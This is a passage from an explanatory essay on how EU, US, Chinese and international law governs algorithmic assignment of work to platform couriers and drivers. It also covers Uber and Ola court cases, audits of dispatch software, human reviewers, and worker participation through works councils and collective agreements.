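Article 9 also doesn't require platforms to disclose the aim of their decision-making systems, though it does require this for monitoring systems. A driver could learn that pickup time counts for more than acceptance history without learning whether the software is maximizing trips, drivers' income or the platform's revenue. The driver could often guess the aim from the parameters, but not always, since a trip's fare counts towards both drivers' income and the platform's revenue.

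Workers can also take their ratings to another platform. That could spare an experienced courier from starting with an empty record, but the directive doesn't require the new platform to consider the old ratings.

Under Article 17, workers' representatives and public authorities can ask for average weekly hours and average income. The article doesn't define hours worked, which leaves open whether standby time counts. Including it almost halved Uber drivers' calculated hourly pay in the Oxford audit. National laws would have to require figures both with and without standby time, or at least specify which to use.

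### Oversight, explanation and review

Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Article 10 gives these people the authority to override the software and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or switching it off.

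This is the strongest rule on whole systems that also protects the self-employed, but it covers only discrimination and infringements of rights. If new dispatch software makes all drivers wait longer between jobs, the evaluation might record the change, but nobody has been discriminated against. A self-employed driver with no right to a minimum wage may also have no right that the longer wait infringes.

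Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. How far this requirement reaches depends on the meaning of "restrict", which the European Union defines in the preamble to include limits on access to work assignments. On a broad reading, Foodinho's old score restricted the accounts of couriers who had to book their slots last, so a person would have had to decide each courier's place in the queue. On a narrow reading, only a block on the account counts. Passing a driver over for one trip surely isn't a restriction, because otherwise dispatch would need a human decision every few seconds. Courts will have to settle the cases in between.

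Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and for a contact person to discuss it with. The preamble extends this to the lack of a decision and to "a set of decisions", so a driver could ask why a whole evening brought no offers. If the platform suspends a worker or withholds pay, it must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

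If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation, but a harsh decision that is lawful can stand. After an infringement, the platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, so one worker's complaint can lead to a change in the system.

### Health and consultation

Article 12 comes closest to limiting the objective itself. It forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their physical or mental health. This makes safety a constraint in the assignment problem. If a delivery company's software rewards speed so heavily that couriers run red lights, the company has to change the reward, no matter how many orders it would lose.

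But Article 12 protects only employees. A self-employed courier with the same app, route and targets would have no claim under it. The European Union says this is because health and safety rights and consultation rights belong to workers as EU law defines them.

Article 13 requires platforms to consult employees' representatives before introducing an automated system or changing one substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, because few union officials could tell from a description of the formula what changing a weight would do. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. Representatives can argue for a different objective, but the platform may go ahead without their agreement. Where employees have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly.

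### After the December 2026 deadline

A directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law. All but four EU countries missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026), reporting the same count by the news site EUobserver, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

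In EU countries that haven't yet put the directive into national law, a courier usually can't enforce it against a private company, although judges should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The GDPR applies throughout the EU without national legislation, so it matters more in the meantime.

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, argue that workers are harmed when governments are late to protect their rights. They cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which found that an algorithm had locked nearly a third out of an account at least once, and that nearly half of those workers were later cleared. They also cite the European Commission's estimate that the EU loses up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions. Fines on governments can be small by comparison. Spain had to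 pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7.2 million a year) for a delay in adopting another directive.

A government might reasonably take longer to get the law right, because a quick law that handled subcontracting badly might protect couriers less than a later one that handled it well. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries but leaves governments to decide how to provide it. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting in food delivery. Without one, a platform could assign every delivery while a small subcontractor was legally the courier's employer. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, wants food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Germany had not published a draft law by the start of December. Still, the governments had two years, and the Bundesrat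 was pressing for a draft before the deadline.

Stawiska reports that unions fear some countries will use the new directive to weaken existing protections. Under its own terms, the directive gives governments no valid grounds for doing so.

### Employers' objections on cost and flexibility

In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell, of the employment law firm Littler, say the presumption of employment and the stricter rules on automated systems could be challenging in some countries. The rules on automated systems cost small platforms more per courier. If an evaluation cost €50,000 every two years, a platform with 5,000 couriers would pay €5 per courier a year, and one with 50 couriers would pay €500. In the directive's preamble, the European Union asks governments not to burden small companies disproportionately, and the directive lets small companies update some information once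 a year instead of twice. But it has no general exemption for small platforms, whose software can also exclude couriers from work.

Uber's main public objection is about flexibility. Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, quotes the company's call for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer". Employment could well reduce that independence, because a platform that had to pay for standby time would have good reason to limit how many people could log in, and some drivers would no longer be able to start work whenever they liked. But this objection concerns Article 5. The rules on data, disclosure, oversight and explanation also apply to self-employed drivers, and a company can explain a suspension without setting drivers' hours.

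### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to ride-hailing in three linked judgments. The drivers were from the UK and Portugal, but Uber and its rival Ola ran their European operations from the Netherlands. In one case, drivers asked how Uber grouped requests for matching, set fares in advance and calculated average ratings (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). In another, drivers asked how Ola allocated rides, and about its "fraud probability score" and its profile of each driver's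 earnings.

The court treated the assignment of rides and the calculation of fares as automated decisions, along with ratings and fraud scores. It could have dismissed each assignment as too small to count, since a single missed trip hardly affects a driver's income. According to WageIndicator, both companies had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. The court also ruled that a PDF did not count as a machine-readable format. Drivers need data that a computer can sort if they want to compare thousands of trips, as the Oxford researchers later did.

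The third case concerned four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the decisions. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the court found these reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions still counted as solely automated. The court found a breach of Article 22 for three of the four drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber was slow to comply, and in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

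Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies can avoid it by giving a human reviewer the time, information and authority to reach a different conclusion. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for platforms by extending its rights to decisions that software only supported.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority decided to fine Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty ever under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers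 enough about these decisions.

Suspicious behaviour included making detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber has appealed. It says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*). The regulators considered the effect significant because even a brief suspension stops a driver from earning. The authority says that Uber has now ended the violations. Uber could do this by changing how it suspends drivers, without changing how it assigns trips.

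### A challenge to dispatch as a whole

A Dutch class action against Uber goes much further. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, reported its launch in September. The claimant, a foundation called WIE International, argues that the ways Uber allocates trips and calculates drivers' pay both violate Article 22. Its summons, published in part as *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK or any of six EU countries.

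The foundation bases its demand for compensation partly on a preliminary estimate it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. Oxera estimated that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of the automated system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337. The averages appear to cover only the drivers who lost money. Like the Oxford audit, the estimate depends on separating the algorithm's effect from other changes in the market.

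If the foundation wins, Uber could not simply add human reviewers. A platform with a million trips a day would need more than 1,000 people on eight-hour shifts to spend 30 seconds on each match, but the whole dispatch cycle lasts only a few seconds. Faster reviews would be as symbolic as those in the 2023 case. Uber is more likely to argue that automated dispatch is necessary for its contracts with drivers, and to offer drivers a way to contest the results afterwards.

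The foundation also wants Uber to stop training its models on drivers' data and to destroy the data it used. This could change what the dispatch system optimizes. Uber uses records of past trips to estimate what a destination is worth and how likely a driver is to accept. Without these estimates, it would have to dispatch by something simpler, such as pickup time. That wouldn't necessarily be better for drivers, because in Uber's own tests the learned values raised driver earnings slightly.

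### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The company might instead show how different personal data would have changed the result.

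The earlier example of batching shows what such an explanation could look like. The software sent driver 2 to rider X and driver 1 to rider Y, for a total pickup time of 7 minutes. If driver 2 wanted Y's trip, the platform could explain that driver 2 would have got it if they had been less than 5 minutes from Y. Driver 1 was 2 minutes from X, so swapping the trips would then have brought the total below 7. This explanation is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't cover why the platform minimizes pickup time instead of, say, giving the better trip to the driver who has earned less.

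The scope of the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions is also uncertain. Metikoš (2023) describes a long-running dispute over whether it covers all such decisions or only those that fall under Article 22. On the narrower view, a driver must first prove that no human took a meaningful part in the decision. The driver needs information from the platform to prove this, but may not be given it until they have done so. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive removes this difficulty for platform workers.

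Companies reasonably object that explanations reveal trade secrets, since a rival could copy a good dispatch formula and drivers could exploit it. The Court of Justice requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to the court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the company may withhold. The Amsterdam court had already ruled that secrecy does not justify withholding information needed to explain a decision. Under Article 21 of the directive, national courts must be able to order the disclosure of confidential evidence and to protect it. A judge could let an independent expert examine a formula's weights without publishing them.

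### The AI Act and military exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. It does so because, according to its preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

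The wording excludes much assignment software. A rule that sends the nearest car uses only location, which is not obviously behaviour or a trait. A dispatch model that predicts which drivers will refuse a trip would probably count, because it uses their behaviour. The Act also doesn't cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably excludes deferred acceptance, though it could cover a model that scores the applicants beforehand.

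Companies that build high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. These duties concern how carefully a company builds and runs its system, so a retailer could meet all of them with software whose only goal is the cheapest lawful rota.

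The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a warehouse worker who gets tasks from software has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

Armed forces are largely exempt from these rules. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include software built only to assign officers to posts. The Platform Work Directive has no military clause, but it doesn't cover armies because they are not digital labour platforms. The GDPR has a narrower exception for activities outside EU law, such as protecting national security, so a European army's routine personnel records may still be covered. None of these laws protects American officers.

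### The United States, China and a global treaty

The United States has no federal law like the directive, and states have taken different approaches. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules would cover even the most innocuous tools. The objection has some force, because a rule that covers every spreadsheet would produce notices that workers are likely to ignore. It applies less to the ban on relying solely on software, which the legislature could have passed separately.

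California's privacy agency has since adopted narrower rules. From January 2027, many larger businesses must notify workers when software fully or substantially replaces human judgement in assigning work, and must explain the software's logic to workers who ask. Workers can opt out of some automated decisions. But a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out from work assignment if its system doesn't unlawfully discriminate and works for the business's purpose, which isn't itself assessed.

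Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline or the terms of employment. It also requires employers to notify workers when using AI for these decisions. Such a law can stop software from giving the worst shifts to one ethnic group, but it does not stop software from giving bad shifts to all workers.

An older California warehouse law affects the objective more directly. Since 2022, large warehouses there have had to tell workers their quotas, and may not set any quota that stops people from taking breaks, using the toilet or working safely. Employers can still maximize output within those limits.

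China has also regulated the targets. In 2021, the government issued guidance that food delivery platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers, and should choose moderate targets and relax delivery times. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that distribute orders and set pay, hours and penalties.

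Suppose five couriers take 22, 25, 28, 31 and 34 minutes over the same route. Only one can meet the strictest target, 22 minutes, while three can meet the median, 28. But if the slower two hurry to reach 28 and the platform recalculates from the new times, the others may speed up to stay ahead, which would lower the target. A moderate target protects couriers for long only if the platform bases it on a safe speed rather than on their recent times.

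The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work in 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it as a global minimum standard. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so a driver in India or the United States gains no new rights from it until their government does so.

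## Human review, audits and workers' say in design

Many of these laws rely on a person who can review and change a decision. That person can catch an obvious mistake, such as sending a bicycle courier to a delivery 15 km away. A fault in the objective is much harder to catch this way, because every assignment it produces can look reasonable.

Suppose a dispatcher reviews a platform's choices between drivers A and B, who are always equally close to the passenger, so either choice is defensible. If the software gives A the better trip 55% of the time, the dispatcher can't detect this from one match, or even from 20, since chance alone would give A the better trip at least 11 times out of 20 about 41% of the time. Over 1,000 matches, A would get the better trip about 550 times, and chance alone would give A that many less than 0.1% of the time.

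Waiting time is even harder to spot, because a reviewer who opens a match doesn't see the drivers who are still waiting. In the earlier example where 70 more drivers logged in, each driver completed about 40% fewer trips, but a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with any of the matches.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

Even with single decisions, a reviewer helps only by knowing something the software doesn't. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. They may have known things about some applicants that the test didn't capture, but their mistakes or biases outweighed that knowledge.

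Managers' overrides look better in studies of scheduling than in studies of hiring. One likely reason is that a store manager has watched the same people work for months, while a hiring manager has often met the applicant only once. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) examines how managers can raise productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. It uses five years of records from more than 500 grocery stores, according to Harvard Business School. The Army's career managers also had facts that the software lacked, such as which officers were qualified for a job.

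Reviewers also have to make the effort to check, and Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how that effort changes as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a recommendation at £2 and catching an error at £20. Checking is worthwhile if the software is wrong more than 10% of the time. At an error rate of 15%, the reviewer checks everything and catches every error. If the company then cuts the error rate to 8%, the reviewer stops checking and all the remaining errors get through, so the final decisions are worse even though the software is better.

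The company could pay reviewers more for catching errors, or change the recommendations the software gives them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested different kinds of recommendation in an online experiment where people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only where they were unsure. To build such a tool, a company has to study where its managers make mistakes, as well as which applicants do well. A rota program designed this way might leave the weekday shifts to the manager and make recommendations only for Saturdays, if the manager's past rotas had left the tills understaffed then. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, though, so managers under pressure might respond differently.

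Recommendations can also influence people who reject them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists with a ratio that is higher for fairer lists. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose among those recommendations, the ratio was 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who skipped them and searched by hand. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then did their own search. If recruiters skip the recommendations for certain kinds of job, part of these differences comes from the jobs. Still, the recruiters clearly weren't just approving the software's recommendations.

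Managers sometimes override a system because they and the company want different things. Amazon has been testing software that recommends how many people should work in each part of a warehouse. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) summarizes a Business Insider report that managers repeatedly overrode the software. One complained that it ignored differences between workers. But managers also wanted to protect their own area's output, and a manager who holds on to workers may leave another area short.

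IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same report, adds that Amazon's internal documents describe overstaffing and hours that managers hid by editing time records. Enforcement was the final goal for 2026 in one planning document, and according to another, Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Amazon called the report's main premise incorrect. It said it was testing the software in a few US warehouses and that managers still made the final decisions.

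Amazon could measure the accuracy of the recommendations by enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts, leaving managers free to override them on the rest, and comparing the whole warehouse's output on the two sets of shifts. Enforcing them everywhere would remove the overrides that show what the software has missed.

People want human reviewers, whatever the reviewers achieve. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hiring processes with different features. Having a human decide after the AI made suggestions raised the chance that people chose a process by 28.7 percentage points, compared with AI deciding alone. A right to appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit each raised it by less. The audit raised it least, although it is the only one of the four features that examines the system's decisions as a whole. The value people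 placed on appeals, opt-outs and audits hardly changed when the system made more errors, which suggests that they wanted these safeguards for more than correcting mistakes.

### Whose records an audit uses

Workers' own records show what the platform offered them and what it paid. The Oxford audit of Uber relied on such records. Binns and colleagues point out that they come from the company's internal systems, so they can reveal scores and categories that an outsider watching the app would never see. But the company designed those categories for its own purposes, and the researchers had to write software to clean and join Uber's files. Platforms often answered requests for records only after complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

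Some companies make it difficult for workers even to request their data. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes requests that people who review social media posts made to two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance. Sama let workers email its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use a form that didn't let them request a copy of their data and a portable version together, so they had to go through the process twice. In one case, Teleperformance sent a worker a new procedure with a broken link, so the worker had to go back to the old form. The study argues that European guidelines on deceptive design treat such obstacles as infringements of people's rights.

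Before sending anything, the moderators listed the data they knew their employer collected. Drivers could do the same. A driver who has seen an acceptance rate in the app, for example, will notice if the company's reply leaves it out.

Researchers can also collect data without using the platform's request system. Calacci and colleagues note that platforms increasingly ban researchers' accounts or charge more for access, which is one reason their FairFare tool collects trip records from drivers. They designed the audit with labour organizers who wanted evidence for a transparency law. Binns and colleagues credit FairFare with influencing a Colorado law. The law makes platforms show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it, but platforms still choose which rides to offer each driver.

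Drivers' records also leave out the trips that went to other drivers. If a driver waits 40 minutes, their data can't show whether the software passed them over for 30 trips or whether nobody nearby wanted a ride. Even pooled data from thousands of drivers will leave out trips that went to drivers outside the group.

Regulators can demand the missing records. Italian inspectors at Foodinho obtained internal records that contradicted the company's account. But inspections are slow, and the Foodinho decision came more than two years after the accident that prompted it. Regulators also judge whether a company broke the law, so they may have no reason to challenge a system whose objective lawfully ignores waiting time.

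The operator has the best access, since it can see the rejected matches and test a different objective. But it also chooses what to measure, and Lyft's published results, for example, leave out drivers' hourly pay. An impact assessment that covers only what the law requires will also miss problems. The Platform Work Directive requires an assessment of risks to data protection, which a dispatch system could pass while leaving drivers idle for half the day.

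### What an auditor should ask for

An audit of the objective needs records that separate the operator's choices from changes in the market.

| Record | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| Weights for each city, with the date of every change | What the operator gives priority to, and whether pay or waiting changed after a new setting |
| Constraints, and how often each one changed the result | Which protections make a difference in practice |
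| Possible matches that the software rejected, with their scores | Who was passed over, and what other weights would have chosen |
| Override logs, with the reason and the outcome | Whether reviewers fix errors, favour certain people or rarely step in |
| Pay and waiting time by group, for all logged-in hours | Who bears the cost of the system's choices |

The rejected matches reveal priorities that nobody wrote down. In the earlier example of two drivers with unequal earnings, the fairer match lowered total income by £2 and narrowed the gap by £22. Software that rejects it gives less weight to narrowing the gap by £1 than to 10p of total income. Thousands of such choices would show roughly how much weight the system gives to equal earnings, if any. An auditor could estimate this even for a model such as DiDi's GenMatch, which has no formula to read.

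An override log with few entries can mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers are approving its recommendations without checking them. The operator can test this by adding some deliberately bad recommendations to the review queue and making sure that none takes effect. If reviewers approve 40 of 50 planted recommendations, their approval of the real ones is weak evidence that those are sound.

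An audit that compares drivers' pay by group should count the time they spend waiting for jobs, because two groups with equal pay per busy hour can still earn different amounts per logged-in hour. If they do, the auditor has to compare drivers who worked at the same times and places to see how much of the difference comes from dispatch.

### Letting people vote on the objective

By the time of an audit, the operator has usually built its system around one objective. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, involves the people affected before the system is built. They applied it to a non-profit service that collects surplus food and has volunteers drive it to organizations that feed people. For each donation, the service had to choose a recipient. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people. *Power to the People?* (2022)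 cites the service as an example of people helping to design the algorithms that serve their communities.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the service's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like distance and poverty. A separate model learned each person's priorities from their answers. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings in a vote.

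The vote awarded points by rank. Suppose four models, one from each group, rank three recipients: a nearby shelter, a food pantry and a distant clinic. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Model | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Shelter | Pantry | Clinic |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Clinic |
| Recipient | Clinic | Pantry | Shelter |
| Staff | Pantry | Clinic | Shelter |

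The pantry wins with five points, against four for the shelter and three for the clinic, because nobody ranks it last. But if the donor's and volunteer's votes counted double, the shelter would win by eight points to seven. So someone still has to decide how much each group's vote counts, and that decision can matter as much as the weights in an ordinary objective.

Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident that the models reflected their beliefs. The resulting algorithm also distributed donations more fairly, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how the organization had made decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how it uses data, but warns that consulting them repeatedly without visible results wears them out.

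Everyone involved in the food service wanted the donations to reach people who needed them. But a delivery platform and its couriers have a conflict over money, so the platform may reject whatever the couriers' models choose. The method would be easier to use where the employer has already set a budget. For example, a supermarket could let its cashiers' models vote among rotas that cost the same, and learn whether the cashiers preferred regular evenings or longer shifts.

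### Works councils and collective agreements

German employees may elect a works council to represent them. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) explains that two of the council's rights come up most often with AI. Section 80 of the Works Constitution Act entitles the council to information. Under Section 87, the employer needs the council's agreement on certain subjects, including technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

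Much assignment software records who did which job and how quickly, so it would fall under the rule on monitoring. Section 87 also covers when the working day starts and ends, which lets a council bargain over the rota. The council could insist, for example, that the software apply a penalty for every shift it moves.

CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, calls this power a veto. It says that works councils that help introduce AI report better acceptance and smoother work, and it advises companies to involve them early. It also recommends agreements that cover categories of AI use rather than individual systems, which a company may soon replace. Such agreements save the employer from negotiating again, but a council that agrees to "scheduling software" in general could find that a later version optimizes a different objective.

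The right of co-determination has limits. LexBlog reports that in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court found that the right didn't cover employees' use of ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts, so the employer couldn't monitor them through the program.

For couriers, a more serious problem is getting a works council at all. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes rulings by regional labour courts on delivery areas with no managers on site. In March 2025, the court in Cologne held that instructions from an app don't amount to the local management that a separate works council requires. A court in Schleswig-Holstein had ruled similarly in August 2024. A platform that replaces local managers with software may therefore remove the couriers' right to elect a local council that could bargain over that software.

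Councils also need people who understand the systems. INCODING, a research project on algorithmic management, reports that a working group of Germany's labour ministry and the metalworkers' union IG Metall called for developers and companies to explain what data their systems use, and for more expertise in assessing the effects of systems already running. Large companies find this easier. At Deutsche Telekom, management and the group works council have made a series of agreements on new technology since 2016. Haipeter et al. (2024) credit the council with important effects on how the company introduced AI, including a manifesto and a digital roadmap. These procedural changes do not necessarily change the shifts employees get.

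In Spain, unions have negotiated rights over algorithms through collective agreements. On 17 December 2021, the delivery platform Just Eat signed one with the union confederations CCOO and UGT. The agreement entitles employees to know the content of the algorithms that govern how work is distributed, according to mind's *Just Eat online food platform negotiates agreement that regulates delivery driver work*. CCOO also negotiated a clause on automated decisions in the banking sector's agreement, according to INCODING's Spanish policy brief.

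Just Eat employs its couriers, and this may influence the system's objective more than their right to information does. A company that pays couriers by the hour has reason to reduce their standby time, which it might do by hiring fewer people or offering shorter shifts. The second Just Eat agreement, signed on 15 January 2025, addresses part of that risk. *Just Eat bolsters collective agreement with greater job stability for delivery staff* (Thibaud, 2025) reports that the agreement raised pay and let couriers work longer hours, while other delivery companies still refused to employ their couriers.

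### Will workers game the rules?

Operators worry that workers will exploit any rule they learn about. They are right to worry when people can change what the software measures without doing what the operator wants. If drivers know that a platform investigates anyone who cancels more than five trips a week, a dishonest driver can stop at five. But if couriers learn that a score rewards punctuality, most can raise their score only by being punctual. A platform could therefore publish its objective, weights and results, and show its fraud thresholds only to the auditor.

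Keeping the rules secret doesn't prevent gaming either. Uber drivers fake their location without seeing the matching formula, and Amazon managers found loopholes in software the company was still testing. An operator can sometimes choose a rule that's safe to publish, such as deferred acceptance, where no one on the applying side can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Simple rules are also easier to check. Binns and colleagues argue that a fixed commission forced Uber to be open about its share, since every driver knew the percentage. Once the share varied from trip to trip, measuring it took a two-year research project.
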